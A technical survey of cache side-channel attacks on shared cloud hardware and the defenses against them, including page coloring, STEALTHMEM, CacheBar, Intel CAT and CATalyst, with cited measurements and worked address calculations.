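# Cache partitioning and hardware isolation as defenses against side-channel attacks, on CPUs and GPUs

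## What leaks through a shared cache, and how can it be stopped?

Cache partitioning divides a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, so that each user of the machine has a separate part. It is one form of hardware isolation, which keeps programs on the same machine from affecting each other through shared hardware. Both matter most in cloud computing, where one server runs work for many customers, or tenants, at the same time.

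The processor and the operating system stop one tenant from reading another's memory, but they do not hide how long memory takes to respond. That time depends partly on what other tenants have just done, so an attacker who measures it can infer their activity, sometimes very precisely. In *FLUSH+RELOAD*, Yarom and Falkner (2014) recovered on average 96.7% of the bits of a secret encryption key after observing a single signature or decryption.

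Such a leak is a side channel, which is a way to learn a secret from a side effect of computation, such as timing, without the victim's cooperation. A covert channel is the same kind of leak used deliberately by two programs that are not allowed to communicate. Covert channels carry more data because the sender helps, but *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) argues that side channels are the real concern in a public cloud, since a malicious program inside a tenant's virtual machine (the simulated computer that the tenant rents) can usually send secrets out over the network without a covert channel.

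### How a cache is organized

Processors move data in blocks called lines, typically 64 bytes long. If a program reads data whose line is already in the cache, the access is a hit; otherwise it is a miss, and the line must come from main memory. On a desktop Intel processor, Yarom and Falkner measured about 44 clock cycles for a hit in the nearest cache and 270 to 290 cycles for nearly all loads from memory. Any program with a sufficiently precise timer can therefore distinguish hits from misses.

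Most processors have three levels of cache. Each core (an independent processing unit on the chip) has its own first-level and second-level caches, and all the cores share the largest cache, called the last-level cache (LLC). Cloud providers generally don't run different tenants on the same core at the same time, so the LLC is the cache that tenants share.

Searching a whole cache on every access would be too slow, so the hardware allows each address only a few places, which together form a set. A way consists of one place from each set. Large caches consist of several physical sections, called slices, each with its own sets.

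Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, found that Intel Skylake-SP server processors were common in Google's data centers. The most common configuration there had 28 LLC slices, each with 2,048 sets of 11 ways. With 64-byte lines, one slice holds 2,048 × 11 × 64 bytes, or 1.375 MB. The whole cache has 28 × 2,048 = 57,344 sets and a capacity of 28 × 1.375 = 38.5 MB.

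The physical address of a piece of data determines where it may go:

| Address bits (counting from 0) | What they select | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | The byte within a line | 64 |
| 16 to 6 | The set within a slice | 2,048 |
| 6 and above | The slice, through a hash function | 28 |

The byte at physical address 1,000,000 is in line 15,625 (1,000,000 ÷ 64). Dividing 15,625 by 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1,289, so the byte belongs in set 1,289 of whichever slice the hash function selects. The address 131,072 bytes later (2,048 × 64) has the same set number, though it may be in a different slice.

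An ordinary program has no access to physical addresses. The operating system hands out memory in pages, usually of 4 KB, and maps the program's own "virtual" addresses onto them. The lowest 12 bits are the same in both kinds of address, so a program can choose bits 11 to 6 of the set number, but the operating system chooses bits 16 to 12. With 2⁵ possible values for those five bits and 28 possible slices, the program can narrow the location of its data only to 896 possible sets. This slows down an attacker, who has to find by experiment which addresses map to the same set. The operating system can also use its control of those bits to place different tenants' data in different sets.

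### Why evicting a directory entry evicts data

When a set is full, bringing in a new line evicts an old one. The effect on other cores depends on how the LLC relates to the private caches.

An inclusive last-level cache (LLC) holds a copy of every line stored in any core's private cache, so when a line leaves the LLC, the hardware must also delete it from the private caches. An attacker on one core can therefore remove data from another core's private cache by filling the LLC set that holds that data. The victim's next use of the data must then go through the shared cache, where the attacker can detect it.

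With Skylake-SP, Intel moved its servers to a non-inclusive design, in which a line may be in a private cache without being in the LLC. This uses cache space more efficiently. Each core has a 1 MB second-level cache, so on a 28-core chip an inclusive LLC could fill 28 of its 38.5 MB with duplicates. The change also seems at first to help security, because evicting a line from the LLC no longer removes it from any core's private cache.

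But the processor still has to keep all copies of a line consistent. If one core writes to a line, the hardware must find and invalidate the old copies in other cores. In an inclusive design, it can check the LLC to see whether any such copy exists. A non-inclusive design needs a separate record, the coherence directory, which Intel calls the snoop filter on its servers. Each directory entry holds a line's address, a list of the cores that have a copy (in the simplest form, one bit per core) and the line's current state, for example whether a core has modified it (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2019, *SecDir*).

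The directory has its own sets and ways, so it can also run out of room. If the hardware dropped an entry but left the line in a core's private cache, a later write by another core would not invalidate that copy, and the first core would keep using stale data. To avoid this, the hardware removes the line from the private cache together with its directory entry. An attacker who fills a directory set can therefore evict lines from another core's private cache, which the non-inclusive design seemed to prevent.

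An attacker can fill a directory set without much difficulty. Zhao and colleagues found by experiment that each snoop filter slice on Skylake-SP has 2,048 sets of 12 ways and uses the same address mapping as the LLC. Intel does not document these details, and the researchers warn that their account may be incomplete. In a simplified model by Yan and colleagues, each set in a directory slice has 23 entries, 11 for lines in the LLC and 12 for lines only in private caches. An attacker who controls seven of eight cores can hold 16 lines in each of those cores' second-level caches and 11 more in the LLC. All 7 × 16 + 11 = 123 lines need entries in the same directory set, and the gap between demand and capacity widens as chips gain cores.

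A defense that divides the LLC but not the directory is therefore incomplete. Wieczorkiewicz, Branco and Lee used this gap to bypass Intel's partitioning feature in *On the Effectiveness of Intel's CAT as a Side-Channel Mitigation Technology*.

### Three ways to spy through a cache

Cache attacks differ in what they require and how much detail they reveal. The most precise is Flush+Reload, which requires the attacker and the victim to share memory. Such sharing is fairly common because it saves space. An operating system may keep one physical copy of a program library that several processes use, and some virtualization software finds identical pages in different virtual machines and merges them. Writing to a shared page creates a separate copy for the writer, but everyone who shares the page can read it.

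The attacker uses a processor instruction to flush a chosen line from every cache on the chip, waits briefly, then loads the line and times the load. A fast load means the line is back in the cache, so the victim must have used it in the meantime. Yarom and Falkner applied this to GnuPG, an encryption program. The version they attacked processed its secret key one bit at a time, squaring a number for every bit and also multiplying it when the bit was 1. By watching the lines that held the code for these operations, they could work out the order in which the operations ran and read most of the key from it. The attack worked between separate virtual machines on different cores.

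Ending memory sharing between tenants stops only Flush+Reload and its close variants. Zhao and colleagues report that clouds have done this by disabling page merging across security boundaries. The attacks described next still work because they need only the attacker's own memory.

In a conflict attack, the attacker learns which cache set the victim used because the victim evicted the attacker's data from it. The best-known example is Prime+Probe. The attacker loads an eviction set, a group of addresses that push all other data out of one chosen cache set (the "prime" step), lets the victim run, then loads the same addresses again and times the loads (the "probe" step). A slow load suggests that the victim brought something into that set. On Skylake-SP, an eviction set needs at least 11 addresses for an LLC set and 12 for a snoop filter set, one for each way.

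This reveals a set rather than an exact line, so unrelated data that falls in the same set can mislead the attacker. Knowing the set is often enough, though. For example, some implementations of the AES cipher look up values in tables at positions that depend on the key. A typical table has 256 entries of four bytes each and covers 16 cache lines, so learning which line the program read reveals four of the eight bits of the table position. Zhao and colleagues made the technique work outside quiet laboratory conditions, between tenants on Google Cloud Run.

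An occupancy attack measures the victim's overall cache use rather than its use of individual sets. The attacker fills much of the LLC with a large buffer and repeatedly times a pass through the whole buffer. The more cache the victim uses, the more of the buffer is evicted and the longer the pass takes. The attacker gets only a rough curve of the victim's cache use over time.

Shusterman, Kang and colleagues found that such curves can identify websites (*Robust Website Fingerprinting Through the Cache Occupancy Channel*, 2018). Their attack ran as JavaScript in a web page and used machine learning to recognize which other site the victim was opening. By then, browsers had made their timers much coarser to prevent cache attacks, but timing a whole buffer needs far less precision than timing one load. The attack still worked, with lower accuracy, in the privacy-focused Tor Browser, whose clock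 ticked only ten times a second. Occupancy attacks are poorly suited to stealing keys from most software, but they need no eviction sets and very little knowledge of how the cache works.

### What isolation should mean

Researchers who work on formal proofs of security use a stricter test for a defense than whether it stops the attacks known today. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) ask for a proof that one security domain (here, a tenant) cannot affect the execution timing of another.

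In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) describe the same idea as a comparison between two runs of a machine that start out identical except for a secret that one tenant holds. If the other tenant cannot tell the runs apart, it has learned nothing about the secret. This must hold whatever the first tenant does, so the test covers covert channels as well as side channels.

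The definition applies to all the hardware that tenants share, not just caches. This includes the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which caches mappings from virtual to physical addresses, branch predictors, which guess what a program will do next, and shared connections to memory. All of these can run faster or slower depending on who used them last or is using them now. Strict isolation also rules out lending unused resources. If a tenant leaves half of its cache unused, giving that half to a neighbor would speed the neighbor up and so reveal that the space was free.

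A secret can also leak through response time, which falls outside the definition. If a web server takes longer to answer when a secret has a certain value, anyone who can time its answers can learn the secret, even if nothing else runs on the machine. Fixing this is mostly up to the software's developers.

### Dividing, clearing and randomizing

Taking away the attacker's clock could in theory stop these attacks without changing the hardware, but Ge and colleagues consider this infeasible except in very constrained settings. The Tor Browser result suggests how coarse a clock would have to be. The three main alternatives all change how tenants use the cache.

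**Dividing the cache in space** gives each tenant places that no other tenant can fill. The cache can be divided by sets, ways or whole slices; NVIDIA GPUs use slices. Prime+Probe fails if the attacker and victim never compete for the same place, because it works by measuring that competition. An occupancy attack also fails if the shares are fixed, but if they change with demand, an attacker may learn something from the size of its own share. Flush+Reload does not rely on competition for space, so the system must also keep tenants from hitting on or flushing the same copy of a line.

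Data that two tenants both write is harder to handle. In *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data*, Ramkrishnan, McCamant and colleagues (2026) point out that a strictly divided cache would have to hold a copy in each part, and that the traffic that keeps the copies consistent can itself affect timing. This matters more between programs that run under one operating system, since separate cloud customers seldom share writable memory.

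**Clearing the cache between users** works when tenants take turns. The system resets the hardware before the next tenant starts, which removes all traces of the previous tenant's activity. In principle this stops all three kinds of attack, and for much of the state inside a core there is no good alternative, because the operating system cannot control where the hardware stores it. However, the time needed to clear a cache depends on how much modified data the last tenant left to write back to memory. Buckley and colleagues explain that the system must therefore always wait for the longest possible clearing time, or the delay becomes a new channel.

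Clearing a cache doesn't protect tenants who run simultaneously. It therefore can't secure the LLC in an ordinary cloud server, where an attacker on one core can watch a victim on another while both are running. Clearing the LLC would also be slow, because a full Skylake-SP LLC contains 630,784 lines and every tenant would have to fetch its data again. Nor does clearing protect two threads running at once on the same core. Heiser and colleagues conclude that the threads of such a core should never belong to different security domains.

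**Randomizing the cache** leaves all the space open to everyone but hides the relation between addresses and sets. In the designs that Wang, Kosak and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Caches in Hardware*, built and tested, the processor puts each address through a function with a secret key and uses the result to decide where the line may go. Attackers can no longer work out from an address which other addresses compete with it. They can still try to discover this by trial and error, and some designs change the key from time to time so that whatever they have learned goes out of date. (Intel's existing slice hash does not give this protection. It is undocumented but has no secret key, and attackers had reverse-engineered such functions by 2015.)

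Randomization is meant to stop conflict attacks, but it only makes them less likely to succeed. On its own it does not stop Flush+Reload, because the attacker flushes and reloads a line by its address and the hardware finds the line wherever the key has put it. It also does not hide how much of the cache a victim uses. Shusterman and colleagues noted that scrambling the cache layout would not prevent their attack, because the attack does not depend on the layout. Most designers of randomized caches left occupancy out of their threat models. *Systematic Evaluation of Randomized Cache Designs against Cache Occupancy* (Chakraborty, Saha and colleagues, 2023) names one exception among the five designs it examined, SassCache, which limits how many cache lines an attacker can occupy by giving each tenant access to only some of the cache. This is a degree of partitioning, and it brings some of the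 loss of usable space that partitioning causes.

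## How does page coloring split a cache in software?

Page coloring divides a cache by controlling where in physical memory each tenant's data goes. It needs no special hardware, because the operating system or hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) already decides which physical pages each tenant gets. If that software never gives two tenants pages that map to the same cache sets, neither tenant can evict the other's data.

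### Where the colors come from

A page's color is the value of the set-number bits that the operating system controls. On Skylake-SP, these are bits 12 through 16, so there are 2⁵ = 32 colors.

The sizes lead to the same number. A 4 KB page contains 64 lines, which go into 64 consecutive sets, so 32 pages cover all 2,048 sets of a slice before the pattern repeats. In general:

number of colors = sets per slice × line size ÷ page size

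The address 1,000,000 from the earlier example is in page 244 (1,000,000 ÷ 4,096, rounded down). Dividing 244 by 32 leaves a remainder of 20, so the page has color 20 and its lines go into sets 1,280 to 1,343. These include set 1,289, where the address belongs.

The formula also shows which other parts of the chip coloring can divide:

| Structure on Skylake-SP | Sets | Page size | Colors |
|---|---|---|---|
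| First-level data cache | 64 | 4 KB | 1 |
| Second-level cache | 1,024 | 4 KB | 16 |
| LLC, per slice | 2,048 | 4 KB | 32 |
| Snoop filter, per slice | 2,048 | 4 KB | 32 |
| LLC, per slice | 2,048 | 2 MB | 1 |

Page coloring needs at least two colors. The first-level cache is too small to have more than one, so the system has to clear it when a core switches between tenants. A 2 MB page is too large to color because it covers every set in the slice 16 times.

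If Zhao and colleagues are right that the snoop filter uses the same address mapping as the LLC, tenants with different colors cannot evict each other's directory entries either. Coloring then avoids the weakness of defenses that divide the LLC but leave the directory shared.

### What a quarter of the colors buys

A tenant given eight of the 32 colors can use 8 × 64 = 512 sets in each of the 28 slices, or 14,336 sets in all. It can use all 11 ways of each set, which gives it 9.625 MB, a quarter of the LLC.

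Since every page has a color, the tenant also gets at most a quarter of the memory, or 64 GB on a server with 256 GB. A program that makes a single pass through a huge database needs a lot of memory but gains little from the cache, yet coloring gives it a large share of both. To get enough cache, a small program that constantly reuses the same few megabytes must hold memory it doesn't need.

Page coloring also reduces how much of the private second-level cache a tenant can use. Four of the five color bits also select the set in that cache, so a tenant with eight LLC colors can use at most half of each core's 1 MB second-level cache, even if no one else runs on that core. If 28 tenants had one core each, most would have a single color, which would give each of them 1.2 MB of the LLC and 64 KB of the second-level cache.

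Changing the shares later is slow. A page's color is part of its physical address, so the system has to copy the data to a page of another color and update the mappings. If a tenant that fills 64 GB goes from eight colors to six, the system must move 16 GB, or about 4.2 million pages.

Coloring also rules out large pages, which programs with a lot of data use to reduce the work of translating addresses. In *Colored Huge Pages*, Kostas, Gizopoulos and Karakostas (2026) used a desktop processor whose second-level TLB holds 1,536 mappings. Those mappings cover 6 MB of memory with 4 KB pages and 3 GB with 2 MB pages. When a mapping is missing from the TLB, the processor has to look it up in the page tables, the records in memory that link virtual pages to physical ones.

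### What hashing changes

Page coloring still works with Intel's slice hash because two lines with different set numbers cannot collide, whichever slices they are in. Each color gets 64 sets in every slice.

Knowing the hash function can provide more colors. If the system knows that two pages always go to different slices, it can give them to different tenants even when their set numbers match. This is simplest when all the lines in a page go to the same slice, which earlier researchers had reported for processors with two, four or eight cores. Yarom, Ge and colleagues (*Mapping the Intel Last-Level Cache*, 2015) studied a six-core Xeon that spread the lines of a single page over several slices. They worked out the function by timing accesses from each core, since a core reaches its own slice fastest (about 42 cycles, against up to 54 for the others). This let them double the number of colors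 from 32 to 64. However, the function may differ between models, so a system that must run on many processors can rely only on the 32.

Page coloring has a much bigger problem if the processor hashes the set number itself by mixing in higher address bits. Bits 16 to 12 then no longer determine where a page's lines go, and pages with different colors may share sets. Software that knows the hash function can sometimes still find groups of pages that don't overlap. Hofmann, Fournet and colleagues developed algorithms that find colorings for several shared components at once in *Gaussian Elimination of Side-channels* (2024). In a randomized cache, the function depends on a secret key, so neither attackers nor the operating system know it, and ordinary coloring is impossible.

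### STEALTHMEM: protecting one page per core

Coloring all of a tenant's memory is wasteful if only a small part of it reveals secrets. A cipher's lookup tables, for example, take up 2 KB for DES and 4 KB for AES or Blowfish. *STEALTHMEM* (Kim, Peinado and Mainar-Ruiz, 2012) therefore gives each virtual machine a single protected page for such data.

In the slides for their talk, *System-Level Protection Against Cache-Based Side Channel Attacks in the Cloud*, they start with a simple version. The hypervisor reserves one color for each virtual machine's protected page and gives no other virtual machine any memory of that color. This wastes about 1% of the memory per virtual machine, which adds up quickly on a busy server. The full design works as follows:

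1. The hypervisor reserves a protected page for each core instead of each virtual machine. When a different virtual machine starts running on the core, the hypervisor saves the old contents of the page and loads those of the new one.
2. It then reads the whole page, which brings all its lines into the cache. They stay there as long as nothing else competes for their sets, because a cache evicts a line only to make room for another.
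3. To avoid wasting the rest of the reserved memory, the hypervisor lends it out but marks the pages as invalid. The first access to such a page causes a page fault, an interruption that hands control to the hypervisor.
4. The hypervisor lets only as many of these pages be active as fit in the cache beside the protected page. With 16 ways, that means 15. If a program needs another, the hypervisor deactivates one of the 15 and reloads the protected page.

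The hypervisor also never runs two virtual machines on the same core at the same time.

Kim and colleagues built STEALTHMEM into Microsoft's Hyper-V. On the SPEC 2006 benchmark, a collection of demanding programs, the average slowdown was 5.9% compared with unmodified Hyper-V. Turning off large pages caused a 4.9% slowdown by itself, so the protection added only about one percentage point. AES encryption that used the protected page ran at 143 MB/s instead of 150 MB/s. They also tested static page coloring, which gives each virtual machine a fixed part of the cache, and concluded that STEALTHMEM performed better.

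The weakness is that developers have to know what to protect. Adapting the three ciphers took between 3 and 34 lines of code, but only because their sensitive tables were easy to identify. The GnuPG attack described earlier tracked which code the program ran, so protecting tables would not have stopped it.

### CacheBar: limiting lines per set

*A Software Approach to Defeating Side Channels in Last-Level Caches* (Zhou, Reiter and Zhang, 2016) presents CacheBar, a modification of Linux that aims to protect whole programs without changing them. It is designed for clouds that separate customers with containers, which are isolated groups of programs that share one operating system. CacheBar lets containers use every color but limits how many lines each container can have in any one set.

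CacheBar does this by counting pages. A page has exactly one line in each of the 64 sets of its color, so a container with at most five active pages of a color can have at most five lines in each of those sets. CacheBar keeps a list of active pages for each container and color. Accessing a page that is not on the list causes a page fault. The kernel then adds the page to the list, removes the least recently used one and flushes that one from the cache. An attacker could still try to use more pages than the limit allows, but handling a page fault takes far longer than the timing differences in a Prime+Probe attack.

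Suppose a set has *w* ways, the attacker may use *a* of them and the victim may use *v*. If the victim would like to use *d* lines, then in the simplest case the number of the attacker's lines that it evicts is:

evictions = max(0, *a* + min(*v*, *d*) − *w*)

Without limits, *a* and *v* both equal *w*, so the attacker sees *d* exactly. With 16 ways and limits of 10 for the attacker and 8 for the victim, the attacker sees no evictions if *d* is 6 or less, one if it is 7, and two if it is 8 or more. CacheBar also picks new limits at random every ten seconds, so the attacker cannot be sure whether two evictions reflect the victim's need or its limit.

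To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to sort the victim's demand into six categories, from no lines to nearly all 16. Its accuracy was 67.5% without CacheBar and 33% with it. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, so CacheBar reduced the leak considerably but did not eliminate it. Typical web servers handled almost as many requests with CacheBar as without it, though responses took about 20% longer. The worst case they tested, a Python server, lost 25% of its throughput.

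CacheBar also defends against Flush+Reload, which coloring doesn't stop when tenants share pages. When a second container uses a shared page that another container has used recently, the kernel gives it a separate copy. The kernel merges the copies once they have been idle for a while. Zhou and colleagues checked the design with an automated verification tool and found a leak in their first version. Just after the kernel made a page shared again, an attacker could reload it and learn whether the victim had used it. They fixed this by flushing the page from the cache when the kernel makes it shared again.

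### Getting around the colors through page tables

STEALTHMEM, CacheBar and ordinary page coloring all restrict the memory that an attacker's program uses directly. *Malicious Management Unit* (van Schaik, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can bypass all three by making the processor's own hardware access the cache.

When the TLB lacks a mapping, the memory management unit (the part of the processor that translates addresses) reads it from the page tables and stores it in the same caches as ordinary data. Page tables also occupy physical pages, and the defenses did not restrict the colors of those pages. An attacker whose own data stays within its permitted colors can therefore look for virtual addresses whose page-table entries fall in the victim's cache sets. Accessing those addresses makes the hardware load the entries and evict the victim's data. Timing the accesses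 again later shows whether the victim has used those sets.

The obvious remedy is to color the page tables as well. Van Schaik and colleagues found that even this was hard to add to existing defenses, and they expected attackers to find other trusted components that could access the cache for them. To isolate a tenant, coloring must cover all the memory the system uses on the tenant's behalf, which is much harder to list than the tenant's own pages.

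### Combining coloring with large pages

Most of STEALTHMEM's slowdown came from losing large pages, and this loss slows programs more as they use more memory. Kostas and colleagues propose a small hardware change that would let systems use page coloring and large pages together.

A normal 2 MB huge page consists of 512 neighboring 4 KB pages. A colored huge page looks the same to the program, but the operating system assembles it from 4 KB pages of the right colors. With eight colors, every eighth page in physical memory has the same color, so the system takes every eighth page from a larger block. The processor can still calculate where each page is because the spacing is regular.

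Taking all 512 pages from one block would require 16 MB of unbroken free memory, which is hard to find on a machine that has been running for a while. The system therefore divides the huge page into eight pieces of 64 pages. Each piece needs only a 2 MB block, which can be anywhere in memory. The TLB entry stores the starting points of all eight pieces. For example, to find data 1 MB and 20 KB into the huge page, the processor selects the piece that starts at 1 MB and goes to page 5 within it (20 ÷ 4), which is 40 physical pages (5 × 8) after the start of the piece.

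No existing processor has such a TLB, so Kostas and colleagues estimated the speed. They ran six memory-intensive programs on a modified version of Linux while other software competed for the cache. They then combined the measured benefits of large pages and coloring:

| Configuration, with competition for the cache | Average run time |
|---|---|
| 4 KB pages, no coloring (baseline) | 100% |
| 4 KB pages, with coloring | 82.6% |
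| Large pages, no coloring | 79% |
| Colored huge pages (estimated) | 66.3% |

The reported 33.7% improvement is relative to small pages in an unpartitioned cache. Many systems already use large pages, and the gain over those is about 16% (66.3 ÷ 79 = 0.84). Both figures are speed gains under heavy competition. Kostas and colleagues did not test the design against attacks.

### Coloring inside a virtual machine

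A page's color depends only on its real physical address, so a cloud customer who wants to color memory without the provider's help lacks the necessary addresses. The operating system in a virtual machine has only "guest-physical" addresses, which the hypervisor maps to real ones.

*Optimizing CPU Cache Utilization in Cloud VMs with Accurate Cache Abstraction* (Tofigh, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliably guest-physical addresses indicate a page's color. On a newly started Google Cloud virtual machine, pages that appeared to have the same color really did. The match fell to 89% after an hour of use and to 43% after 12 hours, apparently because the hypervisor had moved pages. The same type of machine in another Google region showed no such change, so a customer can't predict how long the colors will remain correct.

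The researchers' tool, CacheX, finds the colors by timing instead. It builds one eviction set for each of the second-level cache's 16 colors and checks which set evicts data from a given page. In local tests, where the researchers could look up the real addresses, it identified every color correctly. It cannot distinguish all 32 LLC colors because it cannot determine whether two LLC eviction sets differ in color or only in slice.

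With this information, a customer can keep programs in the same virtual machine from disturbing each other. This does not protect against other customers, whose pages may still have any color. Only the hypervisor can separate customers, because it controls everyone's memory. CacheX also shows that an attacker can use the same timing method to find page colors even when physical addresses are hidden.

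### Coloring in Xen

Xen, an open-source hypervisor, now includes page coloring, but for a different purpose. The Xen Project's *Cache Coloring* presents it as a way to make response times predictable on Arm processors. Embedded computers, such as those in cars and factories, often have to respond within a fixed time. Even if Xen gives an urgent task its own core, the task may miss its deadline if a program on another core evicts its data from the shared cache.

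Nonato (2024) submitted a version of the code tested on Xilinx Zynq chips, and the feature appeared in Xen 4.20 in March 2025. The Linux Foundation's *Xen Project Announces Xen 4.20 Release with Enhanced Security and Performance* (2025) lists it as a performance optimization for Arm rather than a security improvement.

The *Xen cache coloring user guide* calculates the number of colors by dividing the cache size by the number of ways and then by the page size. An Arm Cortex-A53 with a 1 MB, 16-way cache has 1 MB ÷ 16 ÷ 4 KB = 16 colors. This formula works because the processor takes the set number directly from the address. On Skylake-SP it would give 896 colors, 28 times as many as a system can use without knowing the slice hash.

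The guide also explains why this version would not suit a large cloud server. It runs only on 64-bit Arm processors, does not support caches that scramble the set number, and uses only the smallest pages. Some of the hypervisor's memory remains uncolored, so data stored there can still end up in any tenant's sets. The developers intended the feature only for embedded systems with little memory and warn that it will perform worse on larger machines.

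## How does Intel CAT split a cache, and did it stop attacks?

Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT) divides the LLC by ways instead of sets. The processor enforces the division, so the operating system can put a tenant's data on any physical page. This avoids most of the drawbacks of page coloring: large pages still work, the slice hash does not affect the division, and a tenant's share of the cache does not depend on its share of memory.

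Intel designed CAT to stop one program from slowing down another. Intel's *Introduction to Cache Allocation Technology* (2016) gives the example of a "noisy neighbor", such as a video conversion job that fills the cache and slows a more important program on another core. Security researchers soon tried to use CAT to defend against side-channel attacks.

### Classes and masks

CAT sorts programs or virtual machines into classes of service. Each class has a bitmask with one bit for each way of the LLC, and a 1 means that the class may put new data in that way. On a cloud server, the hypervisor manages this as follows:

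1. It writes a mask for each class into the processor's registers.
2. When it runs a virtual machine on a core, it writes the number of that machine's class into a register on the core. The core's memory requests then count toward that class.
3. When the LLC has to make room for a new line, the hardware picks a line to evict only from the ways that the class's mask allows.

According to Intel's developer manual, the 1s in a mask must be contiguous, so a class can expand only into neighboring ways. Changing a class's share of the cache takes a register write, whereas changing it with page coloring may require copying gigabytes of memory.

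Wieczorkiewicz, Branco and Lee tested CAT with the masks below on a Xeon processor whose 33 MB LLC has 11 ways and 24 slices. Each way holds 3 MB across all the slices.

| Virtual machine | Mask | Ways 10 to 0 | Number of ways | Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0x7F0 | 111 1111 0000 | 7 | 21 MB |
| B | 0x00F | 000 0000 1111 | 4 | 12 MB |

The two masks have no 1 in the same position, so in any set A can keep up to seven lines and B up to four. If B needs a fifth line, the hardware evicts one of B's four rather than one of A's.

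Prime+Probe on the LLC's data then fails. B can fill its four ways with data and time its accesses to that data later, but A can't evict any of it. An occupancy attack also fails, because B always has 12 MB however much cache A uses.

Liu, Ge and colleagues (2016) point out in *CATalyst* that a core's class also governs the data that the hardware fetches for a program, including page tables. Attackers could use page tables to get around page coloring, but with CAT, any page-table entries that an attacker makes the hardware load go only into the attacker's own ways.

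### Hits ignore the masks

The masks control only where new data goes. When a program looks for a line, the hardware checks all 11 ways, so the program gets a hit wherever the line is. This lets programs that share memory also share one cached copy.

CAT also does not stop Flush+Reload. If A and B share an encryption library, a line that A has just used is in one of A's ways, but B's reload still hits on it. So a provider that relies on CAT must also keep tenants from sharing memory. Some hardware designs made for security avoid the problem by preventing tenants from hitting on lines in each other's ways.

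Changing a mask does not move or remove lines that are already in the cache. If the hypervisor takes a way from A and gives it to B, A can still hit on its old lines until B replaces them. By timing its accesses to those lines, A could learn something about how B uses the way, so a secure system would have to clear A's lines from the way before reassigning it.

### Running out of classes and ways

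CAT first appeared in 2014 on some Haswell-generation Xeon E5 v3 processors. These had only four classes, and Liu and colleagues report that each mask had to include at least two ways. Their test processor had 20 ways, enough for ten separate shares, but the four classes limited it to four.

The Xeon E5 v4 raised the number of classes to sixteen, according to AnandTech's *The Intel Xeon E5 v4 Review* (2016). Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues saw eight on their Skylake processor, but they had turned on an option that gives each class two masks, one for code and one for data. Intel still supported CAT across its Xeon generations in 2025, and software can read the number of classes from each processor.

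More classes don't help much on an 11-way cache. Even if each mask covers a single way, only 11 tenants can have ways of their own. Each would have 3 MB of cache but only one line in each set, so any two of its lines that needed the same set would keep evicting each other. If a provider rented each core of a 24-core server to a different customer, 13 customers would have no ways of their own. The hypervisor could put several customers in one class, but they could then attack each other as if CAT were off.

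Researchers tried two ways around this shortage. CATalyst protects a few pages for each virtual machine instead of giving each machine its own partition. Another system lets tenants take turns in one partition and clears it between turns.

### CATalyst: pinning pages in the cache

Liu and colleagues, two of whom worked at Intel Labs, rejected giving each virtual machine its own class. They objected that only four classes were available and that fixed shares would hurt machines that needed a lot of cache while others left theirs unused.

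CATalyst divides the LLC into a small "secure" part of two ways and a large part that every virtual machine can use. Three of the four classes can fill only the large part. The fourth can fill only the secure part, and no ordinary program runs in that class.

When the server starts, the hypervisor loads a set of pages into the secure part. For each page, it briefly switches the core to the fourth class, flushes any copy of the page from the rest of the cache, reads the whole page, and switches back. After that, nothing can evict the page, because no running program may put new data in the secure part's ways. Programs can still use the page because CAT's masks don't restrict cache hits, so CATalyst depends on the same property that allows Flush+Reload to work despite CAT.

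Anything the core reads while it is in the fourth class also goes into the secure ways and could push out a protected page. The hypervisor therefore turns off interrupts so that no other code can run during the loading. It also reads the loading code and one word of the page in advance, so that the core doesn't have to load new instructions or page tables during the switch.

Each virtual machine can request some of these pages when it starts, and the hypervisor never gives the same page to two machines. A program that handles a secret has its operating system move the sensitive code or data to a protected page. Every later access to that page hits in the LLC, so it doesn't evict an attacker's data, and the attacker can't slow it down.

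The supply of pages is small, but it can serve more virtual machines than four classes could. One way of one slice holds 128 KB, or 32 pages, so two ways provide 64 pages per core. Liu and colleagues estimated that a provider might run at most 16 virtual machines per core, which leaves four pages for each. They considered this enough for most sensitive code and data.

Several other parts of the system could still remove a protected page from the cache:

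- **Flush instructions.** Some instructions empty whole caches regardless of the masks. The hypervisor has to intercept them. A program can also flush single lines without the hypervisor's involvement, but only in memory that it can access, and tenants share no protected pages.
- **Network cards.** Some Intel processors let network cards write directly into the LLC. These writes have their own way mask, which must leave out the secure ways.
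- **Other processors.** On a server with several processor chips, a write from one chip can remove the line from another chip's cache. Each virtual machine therefore has to stay on the chip that holds its protected pages.

Liu and colleagues built CATalyst with the Xen hypervisor and Linux on an eight-core Haswell server. Their victim was a version of GnuPG with the weakness that Yarom and Falkner had exploited, in which a 1 in the secret key causes an extra multiplication. Their attacker used Prime+Probe to search for the cache set that held the squaring code.

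Without protection, one cache set was active during each squaring and then quiet for three or four time slots if the key bit was 0, or ten or eleven if it was 1. After Liu and colleagues moved the squaring and multiplication code to a protected page, they could no longer find a set with this pattern.

CATalyst reduced the LLC available to programs that did not use its protection by a tenth. These programs ran 0.7% slower on average in the SPEC 2006 benchmarks and 0.5% slower in PARSEC, a collection of multithreaded programs. The largest slowdown was 6.5%. STEALTHMEM slowed SPEC 2006 more, mainly because it gave up large pages, which CATalyst keeps.

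Protected programs slowed down more when they moved data to and from the protected pages more often. AES encryption of a 5 MB file took 17.5% longer when the program did this for every 5 KB of data, but only 0.16% longer when it did so for every 500 KB. GnuPG decryption slowed by less than 0.5%.

Like STEALTHMEM, CATalyst requires developers to know which code and data to protect. It also depends on Haswell's inclusive LLC, which receives a copy of a page as soon as a core reads it. Skylake-SP's LLC is non-inclusive, so new data goes straight to the core's private caches and reaches the LLC only when it is evicted from them. By then the core would normally have switched back to an ordinary class, so the page would probably end up in the unprotected ways. CATalyst would need a different loading method on these processors.

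### Taking turns in one partition

In *Scheduling, Isolation, and Cache Allocation*, Sprabery, Evchenko and colleagues (2018) tried to protect whole programs without changing them. They combined CAT with the other measures it needs, on a Haswell processor with four CAT classes.

Their system reserves some cores and LLC ways for customers who ask for isolation, and uses CAT to separate this region from the rest of the server. To prevent Flush+Reload, the system gives each customer separate copies of the files that containers would normally share. Only one customer runs in the isolated region at a time, and the system clears the cache before the next one starts.

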